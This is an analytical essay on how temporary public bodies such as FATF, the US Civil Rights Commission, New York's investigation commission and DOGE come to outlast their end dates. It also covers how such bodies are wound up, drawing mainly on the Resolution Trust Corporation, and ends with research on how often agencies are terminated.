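Fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH in 1987 because Japanese competitors were overtaking them. They planned five years of joint research on manufacturing, with the Defense Department contributing about $100 million a year and the companies matching it. The government kept paying after the five years ended. In 1994 the consortium's board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996 and have the companies fund SEMATECH themselves. Within a few years they were admitting foreign members, although the founders had wanted to compete with foreign companies.

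*Terminating Institutionalized Termination*, by Gordon Müller-Seitz and Jörg Sydow, attributes the consortium's survival to path dependence, in which early choices make later choices in the same direction more attractive, until it becomes very hard to do anything else. Sydow and two other colleagues described several of these self-reinforcing processes in 2009. People save effort by following arrangements that others already follow, they get better at work they have done before, and they tend to join what they expect others to join.

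This could happen in a research consortium. A company that has lent its engineers for five years knows how to benefit from joint research, and a company that expects its competitors to stay will worry about falling behind if it leaves. All the members can then keep paying for the organization even if none of them wanted a permanent one. But the study looks back at a single consortium that survived, so it can't show how often the same pressures fail to keep a project going.

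### The US Commission on Civil Rights

The Civil Rights Act of 1957 created a commission to investigate complaints that officials were denying citizens the vote, and to study how well the law protected equal rights. The commission had two years to deliver its final report and would cease to exist 60 days later. This end condition resembles the one suggested earlier for the hypothetical Flood Commission, so careless drafting does not explain why the commission outlived its mandate.

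President Eisenhower asked for the first extension in February 1959 because the commission had taken a long time to appoint and staff. In 1963, President Kennedy asked for at least four more years and a new role for the commission as a national clearing house for civil rights information. Unlike Eisenhower's request, this would give the commission work that did not end with a final report. Congress granted one year at first, then added the new role in the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

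| Year of Act | New end date* | Added time | Change to the commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1959 | 2 years (founding term) | |
| 1959 | 1961 | 2 years | |
| 1961 | 1963 | 2 years | |
| 1963 | 1964 | 1 year | |
| 1964 | 1968 | Over 3 years | Clearing house role |
| 1967 | 1973 | 5 years | |
| 1972 | 1978 | Over 5 years | Sex discrimination |
| 1978 | 1983 | 5 years | Age and disability |
| 1983 | 1989 | 6 years | Rebuilt with eight members |
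| 1989 | 1991 | About 2 years | |
| 1991 | 1994 | 3 years | |
| 1994 | 1996 | 2 years | |

*Until 1983, the date was the deadline for the final report, and the commission had up to 60 days more.

In 1983 the commission's authority ran out during a dispute over its members. Mirga (1983), in *Rights Commission's Life Extended After 18-Hour Lapse in Authorization*, reported that President Reagan had fired three of the six commissioners to make room for people closer to his views on subjects such as school desegregation. A bill to simply renew the commission then stalled in the Senate. The commissioners used their last 60 days to publish a report criticising the government's enforcement of civil rights law.

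The commission ended at midnight on 29 November. About 18 hours later, Reagan signed a compromise, already passed by Congress, that created a new commission with the same name. He kept the chairman and the staff director. The president would fill four of the eight seats and congressional leaders the other four. The congressional leaders looked likely to bring back two of the commissioners Reagan had fired.

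Legally this was a successor, but anyone who dealt with the commission would have recognised it as the same organization with a different balance of control. In Mirga's account, the two sides fought over who would sit on it. They used the end date to bargain and did not ask whether the country still needed a commission.

In 1994 Congress set the commission's last expiry date, 30 September 1996. It has not extended that date since, but it has kept funding the commission, which has kept working. Federal practice generally treats an appropriation as enough authority for an agency to continue. Whether the commission has outlived its mandate therefore depends on whether an appropriation counts as a formal renewal. If it does, the commission's mandate has been renewed one year at a time for three decades.

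### New York's Temporary State Commission of Investigation

New York's constitution limits the number of state departments to 20 but lets the legislature create "temporary commissions for special purposes". In 1958 the legislature used this provision to set up a four-member commission to investigate organized crime, law enforcement and misconduct by officials. It replaced a single commissioner of investigation, whose office dated from 1953, according to the State Archives history in SNAC's *New York State Temporary Commission of Investigation*.

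The founding law was due to expire after five years, on 30 April 1963. In April 1962, more than a year before the deadline, the legislature extended it to 1965. The following year, a man contesting an order to commit him to jail argued that the commissioners had no authority because their own terms had ended on the original date and nobody had reappointed them. The New York Supreme Court (1963), a trial court despite its name, held that they could stay in office until successors took over. The judge considered the commission clearly temporary, citing a dictionary definition of the word as "continuing for a time only". Under that definition, a body can be extended indefinitely and still count as temporary, as long as each extension has an end date.

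Ten years later another trial judge, Russell Hunt, rejected this. By then the legislature had extended the commission to 1975. Hunt counted 22 years from the creation of the commissioner's office in 1953, or 17 from the commission's own founding, and ruled that the law behind it was unconstitutional because the commission was no longer temporary. He also pointed out that an earlier crime commission, which had proposed the idea, had recommended a permanent body. The legislature may have called the commission temporary more to satisfy the constitution than because anyone planned to close it.

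The commission lasted another 36 years after the ruling. The legislature usually renewed it for three years at a time. In 1983 it added two seats, giving each legislative leader a second appointment.

The commission ended in 2009, when it was due to expire again on 31 March. Bauman and Virtanen (2009) reported in *N.Y. investigation commission faces possible sunset* that it had not fully investigated an elected state official for at least 30 years. One commissioner, George Friedman, said that the commission acted only on complaints and that other investigators sometimes got to a case first. Blair Horner, of the New York Public Interest Research Group, blamed political influence. Commissioners earned more than $100,000 a year and owed their jobs to the governor and the legislative leaders, which made them unlikely to investigate those officials.

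Governor David Paterson proposed to save $4.15 million by letting the commission lapse. The commission argued for merging with two other state watchdogs. It stopped work on 1 April, when its funding ended, almost 51 years after it had started. For half a century, the people who could have let the commission expire chose not to, although its expiry date was real.

### The Financial Action Task Force

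The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, was originally given about nine months to do its work. G7 leaders set it up in their Paris summit declaration of July 1989, which is on the American Presidency Project website. They asked it to assess what countries were already doing to keep criminals from laundering money through banks, consider further measures, and report by April 1990.

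The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) produced 40 recommendations. In May 1990 its members' finance ministers agreed to reconvene it for a second year to assess and encourage compliance with them. The G7 leaders endorsed this in July, in a declaration that the G7 Research Group has put online. In June 1991, according to a later FATF report, ministers from all the member governments decided to continue the task force for "at least the next three years", partly so that members could evaluate one another.

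Later terms ended in 1999, 2004, 2012 and 2020. FATF itself made the case for the 1999–2004 term, in a report included in the OECD's *Ministerial Meeting Statement on Money Laundering* (1998). It told ministers that no other organization had the expertise to take over. It also set a target that a worldwide network against money laundering should ideally exist by the beginning of 2005, and promised an assessment of its achievements and future in 2003–2004.

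By the time of that assessment, FATF had also started work on terrorist financing, following the attacks of September 2001. In 2012 it added the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and *Ministers renew the mandate of the Financial Action Task Force until 2020* mentions this threat in connection with that year's renewal. In April 2019 ministers made the mandate open-ended. FATF (2019) explains that the threats are "enduring concerns", although this was arguably also true when FATF was founded in 1989.

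FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), reports that its membership had grown from 16 to 38 and its full-time staff from three to 50. Nine regional bodies on the same model brought the network to 205 jurisdictions, and a typical plenary week involved more than 700 officials and about 180 papers.

### An open conversion in Britain

In April 2023 the British government announced a task force on the most capable AI models, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million of initial funding. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body with the same chair. Companies would keep releasing new models and the government wanted to test them, which was an easily checked reason to make the body permanent. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

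New York needed a permanent investigator in 1958, according to its own crime commission, but spent the next half-century extending a temporary one. The British government decided after about seven months to turn its task force into a permanent institute, and it announced the decision, so opponents knew what they were opposing. But seven months was a short record on which to judge the task force. Ministers also set up the institute without an Act of Parliament, and it had no end date that would make a later government reconsider it. A sponsor that openly makes a body permanent could address both the short record and the lack of an end date by fixing a date for an outside review.

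### Which signs appear first

Six developments tend to accompany the change from temporary to permanent. They become visible at very different times.

| Sign | What an observer could look for | An early appearance |
|---|---|---|
| The problem recurs | A job with no last instance | New York, 1958, before the commission started |
| The body recommends its own continuation | A request for another term from the body or its members | FATF, May 1990, ten months after its founding |
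| The task widens | New verbs or subjects in an extension | FATF, July 1990 |
| Staff and money become regular | Buildings, salaried posts, a yearly budget line | SEMATECH, 1988, when it built its own plant in Texas |
| Extensions grow longer | Each new term compared with the one before | FATF, 1991 |
| Outsiders rely on the output | Other organizations' rules or structures that depend on the body | FATF, by 1998 |

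A recurring problem is apparent before a temporary body first meets, but it is a weaker sign of permanence than it seems. Criminals were always going to launder money, for example, and officials in New York were always going to be tempted by corruption. Such problems make it likely that somebody will continue the work, but not necessarily the temporary body.

In 1990 the G7 asked for a second task force "similar to the FATF", to stop illegal drug makers from getting the chemicals they need. That problem also recurs, but the Chemical Action Task Force reported in 1991 and did not become a standing organization. The International Narcotics Control Board already had the job of monitoring those chemicals under a United Nations convention. FATF told its ministers in 1998 that there was no comparable body to take over its own work. A temporary body that deals with a recurring problem therefore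 has a good chance of staying if no existing organization could take on the work.

When a temporary body recommends its own continuation, that is an early but weak sign of permanence, because nearly everyone in such a body can think of something left to do. New York's commission made its case in 2009 and lost. Who decides on the request matters more. The G7 leaders created FATF, but by May 1990 the finance ministers of its members were agreeing on its next term, and the G7 leaders endorsed the decision two months later. The officials who did FATF's work also came from member governments, so the task force was in effect asking its own members for permission. An observer could have noticed this within a year of FATF's creation from the order of these decisions.

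A widening task is probably the most informative early sign, and it usually shows in the wording of an extension. Eisenhower asked for more time so that the Civil Rights Commission could finish the report it already owed. Kennedy also got its end date moved back, but he wanted it to do a different job, which could not be finished. FATF's task changed in the same way in a single year, from assessing what countries were doing to helping them comply, and then to evaluating them in rounds. Each round leads to another because some countries fail and the rules change between rounds. In 1998, with its term about to run out, FATF was already planning a third round to start in 2001.

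A temporary body whose task has been extended is becoming permanent if the task no longer has a last step that an outsider could recognise. This test would have missed New York's commission, because its subjects were so broad from the beginning that they hardly needed widening.

Regular staff and money are less clear signs of permanence. Bakker and colleagues point out that the people in an organization can be temporary while its structure is permanent, or the other way round. FATF changed its president every year and borrowed some of its staff from member governments, so this turnover could make it look temporary even as its secretariat grew steadily. The 2019 mandate also lengthened the president's term from one year to two, but by then FATF was already widely understood to be permanent.

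Funding mattered more than legal end dates for both American commissions. The Civil Rights Commission has outlasted its last legal end date by about 30 years because Congress keeps funding it, and New York's commission stopped work when its appropriation ended. The draft budget is therefore a better guide than the founding law to whether a body is about to end. An early sign of permanence is a change from a single grant for the whole job to annual funding, since officials usually base next year's budget on this year's.

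FATF's extensions grew from one year to three, then five, five, eight and eight, so ministers had to consider renewal less often. They renewed it three times in its first five years but only twice between 2005 and 2019. The other cases fit this pattern less well. The Civil Rights Commission's terms grew until 1983, then shrank, and then ended, but the commission continued. New York's commission usually received three years at a time and lasted for half a century. Lengthening terms are therefore a reason to suspect that a body is becoming permanent, but a body with short terms may be becoming permanent too.

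Reliance by outside organisations develops late and is the hardest to reverse. By 1998 FATF had regional bodies modelled on it in the Caribbean and the Asia-Pacific. By 2019 every member had a national unit to receive reports of suspicious transactions, and the UN Security Council had recognised FATF's role in a resolution. Closing FATF would have left all of them with no one to update the rules. New York's commission had no comparable set of organisations relying on it. Good-government groups wanted an independent watchdog but did not much mind whether this one survived. An observer can ask who would have to change their procedures if the body closed next month. If the body is still temporary in practice, few should have to.

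### Were the bodies simply worth keeping?

A simpler explanation for all these histories is that the sponsors renewed the bodies because the work was worth the cost. On this view, the signs of permanence are only signs of success. Governments rely on FATF's rules because the rules are useful, FATF's task widened because it had done the first one well, and its terms lengthened because ministers saw no point in repeating the same discussion every year.

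A long record of renewals is often weak evidence that a body is useful. The Civil Rights Commission received seven extensions before it lapsed in 1983. Suppose a sponsor renews useful bodies 95 percent of the time and useless ones 85 percent of the time, and an observer initially considers a body equally likely to be either. After seven renewals, the observer should be only about 69 percent confident that the body is useful. If the sponsor renewed useless bodies just half the time, the same record would justify 99 percent confidence. The number of renewals therefore matters less than how often the sponsor refuses to renew useless bodies, and the low closure rates in Texas and under the US advisory committee rules suggest that sponsors seldom refuse.

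Better evidence would show whether renewal depended on results. In New York it apparently did not. The legislature renewed the commission for decades during which, according to Bauman and Virtanen, the commission left elected state officials largely alone. It did investigate other matters in its later years, including a county sheriff's department and unpaid property taxes, but legislators may have valued a watchdog that did not bother them. A body can be worth keeping to its sponsor for reasons quite different from the public's.

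FATF's 1998 target was a fairer test. If ministers cared about results, they should have asked what FATF was still for if the network was complete by 2005, or why it was incomplete if it wasn't. Before they had to answer either question, terrorist financing gave them a new and good reason to continue, but this also meant that the original target no longer determined whether FATF continued. A sponsor who wants to learn from a target has to judge the old task separately before adding a new one.

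The anniversary history contains evidence that FATF changed what governments do. In 2015 FATF reviewed laws on terrorist financing, and 96 countries then passed new ones. Spain secured eight times as many convictions for money laundering in 2015 as in 2002. These figures show influence and activity, but they do not measure whether criminals now find it harder to launder money, which is what the G7 leaders wanted in 1989.

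The best way to learn whether FATF's recommendations work would have been to compare countries that followed them with similar countries that did not. In the early 1990s, when FATF had few members, many countries were still outside it. Now that the network includes 205 jurisdictions, hardly any are left to compare. Rules are much harder to evaluate once they have spread everywhere, so a body's sponsor needs to collect this evidence in the first few terms.

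A lapse can also show whether a body still has support, because supporters have to act to bring it back. Congress and the president did so within a day in 1983, which suggests that enough of them wanted a civil rights commission of some kind. But they had settled the terms before the old one ended, and most of the argument had been about appointments. A lapse of several months would have been better evidence, because it would have shown whether anyone noticed the missing reports.

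SEMATECH comes closest to passing a real test of its worth. After 1996 its members were spending their own money, and they knew they could leave because LSI Logic, Micron and Harris had left a few years earlier. This evidence is not conclusive, since companies may have stayed mainly because their competitors did. Comparing the members' later performance with that of the three companies that left would help, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

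A government can approximate the same test by asking the departments that use a body's work to pay for it from their own budgets. This arrangement would be unfair to a body such as the Civil Rights Commission, whose job includes criticising the departments paying for it. It would suit a technical panel, and a department that declined to pay would at least have to explain why it wanted the panel to continue.

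## Closing a body when its time is up

Closing a body takes work, even when it has an end condition. Staff have to find other jobs, files have to be transferred, and a lawsuit may still be pending. If nobody has planned for this, the sponsor must either keep the body open a little longer or abandon its unfinished work.

Small advisory bodies have little to wind up. Glassman (2008), in *Congressional Commissions*, counted more than 80 temporary commissions that Congress had set up in the previous 20 years. Their end dates were tied to finishing their tasks, which for most meant only delivering a report.

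Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) in August 1989 to deal with the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan institutions, or "thrifts". According to GAO's *Financial Audit* (1996), it closed 747 thrifts with $402 billion in assets, protected 25 million depositor accounts and cost an estimated $87.9 billion. Despite the scale of this work, it shut on 31 December 1995, a year earlier than Congress had first planned.

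### Confirming the date

The sponsor should confirm well in advance that the body will end, and appoint someone to close it. When Congress brought forward the Resolution Trust Corporation's end date in December 1993, the same law required a task force to plan the handover to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Two executives from each organization started work in February 1994, 22 months before the end. Because of the earlier date, the FDIC inherited more unfinished work than planners had expected.

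The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had no closure plan that the public could see. President Trump's order of January 2025 renamed an existing White House technology office the U.S. DOGE Service and set up a temporary organization inside it, due to end on 4 July 2026. Two days before that, Bogardus and Waldman (2026) reported in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* that the White House had not answered questions about whether DOGE would officially close or already had. Officials had also contradicted one another the previous autumn about whether it still existed. Such confusion strongly suggests that nobody is managing the closure.

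A body that ends when it delivers its report may instead have no time left for anything else. President Johnson created the Kerner Commission to study the American riots of 1967. His order gave it a year to present its final report and required it to terminate when it did. The commission thought its findings were urgent, so it combined its interim and final reports, finished on 1 March 1968, almost five months early, and ceased to exist the same day. Allowing 60 days between report and closure, as suggested earlier for the invented Flood Commission, would avoid this.

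### Keeping enough staff to the end

Staff need enough notice to find other work, but giving notice also encourages them to leave. The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) dealt with this mainly by hiring temporary staff. In *The Statutory Transition of the Remaining Operations of the Resolution Trust Corporation*, Helfer (1995), who chaired the FDIC, told the Senate that almost every new RTC employee since early 1992 had received a temporary appointment. The FDIC had adopted the same policy. By April 1995 the RTC had shrunk from 8,500 staff to about 5,200, three-quarters of them on fixed terms that managers could let expire. About 1,300 permanent employees had a right to a job at the FDIC, and some 900 others had already moved there.

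The RTC could also pay employees bonuses for closing thrifts and selling assets quickly because it was free from ordinary civil service pay rules, according to the IBM Center for the Business of Government. Employees could therefore gain by working themselves out of a job. The bonuses rewarded speed but not necessarily good prices, and auditors and others accused the RTC of selling too cheaply. Gianni (1995), in *Resolution Trust Corporation*, testified for GAO that the RTC had never finished the comparison of sales methods that GAO had recommended, so it is hard to know how much selling quickly cost.

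A sponsor who offers staff a closing bonus should tie part of it to the condition in which they leave the work. For the Flood Commission's engineers, that part could depend on whether they have handed over a working river model.

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, an earlier federal body, closed more slowly than the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC). It refinanced a million mortgages in the 1930s and had more than 20,000 employees at its peak in 1934. As the work shrank, the corporation moved its state offices' duties to regional offices and then merged those. It encouraged borrowers to repay early, and for years it resisted pressure from the savings industry to sell its good loans. It had roughly broken even when it closed in 1951, but it had taken 18 years, against the RTC's six, and its outside contractors had tended to lose interest as the work dwindled.

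Staffing problems often appear first in the jobs that check other people's work. Gianni warned that a shrinking RTC would have fewer people to correct errors in its data just before the FDIC began to depend on that data. Decisions about who gets to stay can also cause resentment. In late 1995, American Banker's *RTC Workers File Complaint Over Termination Process* reported that 552 people would keep working after the shutdown while 1,843 lost their jobs. Four employees in Atlanta complained that managers had picked people before setting the selection procedure.

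Only one of that year's 21 grievances challenged the extensions, even though the organization was cutting so many jobs. Close to 1,000 employees, about half of whom were about to lose their jobs, came to a closing celebration with a high school marching band, according to American Banker's *1,000 Join in Celebrating 'Mission Accomplished' That Leaves 500*.

### The final report and the records

A final report should let an outsider check what the body did. The Resolution Trust Corporation's last accounts ran to the day it closed, so the FDIC had to prepare them. GAO audited the accounts and found them reliable in all material respects.

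Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress just before DOGE's end date that there were no plans for a closing report. DOGE's website claimed savings of $215 billion, about a tenth of the $2 trillion that Elon Musk, its first leader, had promised. Nobody had updated the site's list of savings since 1 January. Senator Thom Tillis asked Vought in July where he had booked the savings. After a body closes, people can keep quoting its figures, but nobody has the job of defending or correcting them.

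Records also need a named keeper before the body closes. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published a month after the end date, identified 206 people who had held DOGE positions in the President's executive office. That office did not provide their training records or financial disclosures, and 10 of the 25 other agencies GAO asked did not provide what it requested. Nine agencies gave information on 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training, 38 had filed financial disclosures and 18 had completed records management training. Some of the rest may have done so at the agencies that lent them.

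FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures* reported that the Office of Government Ethics told GAO it could not review a programme that no longer existed. The ethics office normally reviews an agency every three or four years, so a body with an 18-month life can easily start and end between reviews. The founding document of a short-lived body should schedule an audit before the end date, while the people who can answer questions still work there.

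### Handing over unfinished work

Helfer's testimony, six months before the RTC closed, set out what the FDIC expected to receive:

| Left over | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Unsold assets | $8–10 billion, many of them hard to sell |
| Failed thrifts with affairs still to settle | 300 |
| Active contracts | About 700, worth about $700 million |
| Finished contracts awaiting final settlement | About 1,400 |
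| Open audit reports | 350 |

The assets on the list were only about 2 percent of what the RTC had taken on, but they were the worst ones, such as land contaminated with hazardous materials. This is probably typical, since a body under time pressure does the easy work first. A sponsor should therefore not assume that the last 2 percent of the work will take only 2 percent of the effort.

The task force reviewed 76 differences in how the two organizations worked, and the FDIC adopted 50 of the RTC's practices. The task force also sorted the RTC's 63 computer systems. The FDIC took 19 for general use and 22 only until the RTC's work was finished, temporarily ran eight alongside its own, and did not take the other 14. Limiting the use of the 22 systems was sensible, because keeping the tools for a temporary job can become a reason to continue the job.

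Closing offices in stages helped too. American Banker described a plan to move most of the Denver office's work to California and Dallas by the end of March 1995, and most of Kansas City's to an FDIC office in Chicago by the end of June. Staff would then discover a missing file while the people who knew about it still had six months left at the RTC.

The FDIC took on some of the RTC's faults along with its work. GAO found that the RTC's controls still did not fully protect some data files and programs from unauthorised access, and the FDIC expected to complete the last corrections by September 1996. Early contracts were a worse problem, because although the RTC had improved its contracting over the years, Gianni told the Senate that the RTC could not be sure of recovering everything it was owed under contracts from before the improvements. A temporary body that starts in a hurry may not have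 good controls until it is about to close.

People outside the organization also need to know whom to deal with after it closes. Nine days before the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) shut down, it and the FDIC published *Effectiveness of RTC Regulations After RTC Termination* (1995), a notice about the status of the RTC's rules. Without such a notice, people are likely to keep sending letters and payments to a closed body's old address.

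### Money left over

Gianni expected the RTC to finish with about $14.8 billion unspent from its $105 billion for losses. Helfer wanted enough of this money set aside for the FDIC to complete the work without asking Congress for more every year. Whatever the FDIC did not need would go back to the Treasury.

If the reserve for a closed body's remaining work is too small, the agency that takes over the work has to choose between neglecting it and requesting more money. If nobody has to return the surplus, somebody will probably find a use for it, and it can pay for a body that no longer has a job. An account that still has money in it but no date for returning the money is a warning sign.

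The debts that fund a temporary body can last much longer than the body itself. Part of the RTC's money came from $30 billion of bonds that a separate government company had issued, and these would not be fully repaid until about 2030. The law at first kept a reduced version of the RTC's oversight board to supervise that company.

### What ending does in law

On 28 February 1968, two days before the Kerner Commission ended, Sherman Skolnick and Jean MacDonald sued it for a copy of "The Fruits of Racism", a study they said it had suppressed. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 1970. Swygert (1970), in *Skolnick v. Kerner*, wrote that the commission had become *functus officio* on 1 March, meaning that it had done its job and had no further authority. Nobody had taken over its duties, so the court could not order anyone to hand over the document. The court therefore never decided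 whether the public was entitled to see the study.

The ruling depends on the lack of a successor. The RTC's legal disputes survived because the FDIC took over its liabilities as well as its assets. A sponsor with something to hide therefore has a reason to leave no successor. A founding document can prevent that by giving an archive or ministry the body's records and the duty to answer requests for them.

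Several courts have heard cases involving DOGE. In June 2026 the government asked Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander to dismiss one about access to Social Security data, arguing that DOGE would soon be gone. She refused, comparing DOGE to a company going out of business. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026), she wrote that it "cannot escape responsibility for the conduct it undertook while it existed".

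In September a New York judge dismissed several states' lawsuit over DOGE's access to Treasury data, finding the access claims moot because DOGE had dissolved, according to Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*. In October, however, Judge Denise Cote ruled that the government's personnel office had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

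These decisions are more consistent than they look. A court has little reason to order a body that no longer exists to stop doing something, but it can still judge what happened earlier if a surviving agency took part, as the personnel office did, and can answer for its own conduct.

More than three months after DOGE's end date, the courts have not decided whether the public can use the Freedom of Information Act to request its records. In October the Supreme Court agreed to review whether a lower court could allow limited evidence-gathering on whether DOGE was an agency covered by the act, according to Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute*.

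### How much of DOGE ended?

The four questions about entity, staff, function and powers give different answers for DOGE.

DOGE's temporary organization ended as a legal entity on 4 July 2026. The U.S. DOGE Service did not end with it, because it had existed since 2014, originally as the U.S. Digital Service, and the 2025 order gave it no end date. Musk had already left in May 2025, and that November Defense One (2025) reported that Scott Kupor, the head of the personnel office, had said DOGE no longer had centralized leadership.

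GAO found that at least 128 of the 206 staff had left their posts in the President's executive office by the end of January 2026, though this did not always mean leaving government. In December 2025 a National Institutes of Health employee told Fortune (2025) that the health department still had plenty of DOGE people, now on its own payroll. A *Washington Post* analysis in July 2026 found nearly two dozen people in government whom DOGE had hired or vetted. The number may be higher, since DOGE never published a list of its members.

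Meanwhile, the permanent office was hiring. Chase Ausley, one of its directors, said in April 2026 that it had about 90 employees and would soon have nearly 100, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026). The White House asked Congress for $35 million to run the office.

Its function is now closer to what it was before 2025. When FedScoop asked whether cutting staff and contracts was still part of the mission, Ausley said the office was focused on technology for agencies. He was working on ways for health providers to share patient records. Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026) also mentions online passport renewals and veterans' benefits. However, a former engineer at the office called it "a different organization" from the old Digital Service.

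The wider campaign to shrink the workforce had also slowed. NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* (2026) counted over 104,000 federal job advertisements in the first five months of 2026, up from about 68,900 in the last five months of 2025.

A body's powers are the hardest thing to trace after it closes. In early 2025 Trump ordered agencies to consult their own DOGE team leaders about hiring plans, contracts and grants. GAO points out that the U.S. DOGE Service and staff in the agencies could continue some of this work, because the founding order ended only the temporary organization. The government says all DOGE members have left the Social Security Administration, but the plaintiffs in Hollander's case reply that two senior officials with links to DOGE are still there.

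DOGE's temporary organization closed on the day its founding order set, so it did not outlive its mandate. But the closure changed less than Musk's promise that DOGE would "delete itself" suggested, because its leader and much of its staff had already left and the office that housed it was permanent. An order that puts a temporary body inside a permanent one should therefore list which posts, access to data and consultation rights end when the temporary body closes. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the permanent body is continuing its own work or the temporary body's.

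### Two watchdogs, two decisions

Two temporary spending watchdogs reached their end dates within a few months of each other. Congress closed the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction and extended the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee.

The 2008 law that created the Afghanistan office required it to close 180 days after unspent reconstruction funds fell below $250 million. In late 2024 Congress replaced this condition with a fixed date, 31 January 2026. American troops had left Afghanistan in 2021 and the government ended most remaining aid in 2025, which left little to inspect. The office published its last full report in December 2025, estimating that waste, fraud and abuse had consumed at least $26 billion, and closed on time. Permanent inspectors general already covered the departments that had spent the money.

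Congress set up the pandemic committee in March 2020 to coordinate inspectors general who were checking emergency spending. It was due to end on 30 September 2025, but that July a tax and spending law extended it to 2034. Prosecutors still had years to bring cases over fraudulent pandemic loans, and the committee had built a data system that could spot suspicious patterns across programmes. GAO had urged Congress to make that kind of analysis permanent.

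How much each watchdog was still needed seems to explain their different outcomes fairly well. The Afghanistan office had run out of subject matter, while the pandemic committee had unfinished cases and a data system that other investigators wanted. However, the 2025 law also gave the committee new spending to watch, including money from the law itself, and there will always be more fraud in government programmes to investigate. If Congress values the data system, it could have moved it to a permanent office and let the committee close after finishing the pandemic cases.

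### When a successor defeats the end date

A successor can be public, like the FDIC, or private. After the 9/11 Commission closed in August 2004, its ten members set up a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press the government to act on their recommendations. In December 2005 the group graded the government's progress, giving more Fs than As, and then shut down.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. Its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to carry on the work, with the commission's executive director in charge. The project was still publishing reports and running a large annual conference in 2025.

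| Ended body | Successor | Who chose it | How the successor ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution Trust Corporation | FDIC, for the remaining work | Congress, in the founding law | The work runs out as assets sell and claims settle |
| DOGE's temporary organization | Possibly the U.S. DOGE Service | Nobody, explicitly | No end date |
| 9/11 Commission | 9/11 Public Discourse Project | The former commissioners | It closed after its report card |
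| Commission on AI | Special Competitive Studies Project | The former chairman | No end date |

The transfer of the Resolution Trust Corporation's (RTC) remaining work to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is the clearest case of a sound handover. Congress decided on it in advance, the FDIC took on narrower duties than the RTC had held, and the work would eventually end. Unlike the Kerner Commission's closure, the transfer also gave claimants somebody to deal with.

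A private successor does not strictly extend an official body past its end date, because it has no right to public money and no power to demand documents. It can still do useful work by checking a year later whether anyone followed the original body's advice. Ministers know that a commission that closes soon after its report cannot do this. The private group that succeeded the 9/11 Commission checked what had been done about the commission's advice and then closed.

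The AI project is harder to judge. It has gone well beyond following up the commission's report, and officials may listen to it partly because of its official past. A federal court held in 2020 that the commission had to follow the law on open advisory meetings, but the project is a private group, so it can meet in private and its donors can shape what it studies. The concern is that Congress ended a public commission and now hears from much the same leadership on terms that Congress did not set. Officials can limit this problem by giving the project's advice no more weight than any other privately funded group's.

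An end date fails if the same people carry on the same task in a public successor without a new decision that they should. The National Design Studio, a White House office of about 100 people that redesigns government websites, is a partial example. Joe Gebbia, who used to work for DOGE, leads it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that many of its members see it as DOGE's spiritual successor. But its job is much narrower than DOGE's and the White House created it openly, so a shared outlook and some of the same people do not make it the same body.

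The hypothetical Flood Defence Office, which hired half the Flood Commission's staff, passes this test as long as it inspects the new defences. If it began holding hearings into the causes of older floods, it would be resuming the commission's work with a permanent budget.

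## Measuring how often public bodies end

People write histories of public bodies that survive, and rarely of a board that closed after three years, so individual cases can't show how long these bodies usually last. To judge whether one has lasted unusually long, an observer needs to know how often similar bodies end in a given period. Most of the research covers American federal agencies, and its estimates of this rate differ by a factor of more than ten.

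### Two lists, fifty years apart

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) was one of the first attempts to measure how often public bodies end. Kaufman compared the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that about 85 percent of the 1923 group still existed. If the losses came at a steady rate, about a third of one percent ended each year, and half would last more than two centuries.

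Combining the two lists gives an even lower rate, 27 endings among 421 organizations. But organizations that appear only on the 1973 list cannot have ended by then, so including them makes endings look rarer than they were.

More seriously, the method misses every organization that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. The New Deal produced many of these. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) counts 63 federal bodies that began between 1933 and 1936, in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. About 34 lasted 12 years or less, so they began and ended between Kaufman's two dates. Some would not have qualified for his lists anyway, because they were outside the executive departments. Only 16 of the 63 still existed at the end of 2007.

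Kaufman admitted that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity", and every organization on his first list had already survived until 1923. His figure is a reasonable guide to how long an established bureau will last, but a poor one for a new body.

### Following agencies from the start

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the US Government Manual, an official directory that also lists abolished agencies, to find 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis reports this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent.

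That share still mixes agencies that had only one year in which to end and agencies that had fifty. Researchers avoid this problem by using the hazard rate, the chance that a body that still exists at a given age will end in the next period. The table below shows the calculation for ten invented bodies.

| Year of life | Alive at the start | Ended during the year | Hazard rate | Still alive when the records stop |
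|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 33% | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 3 |

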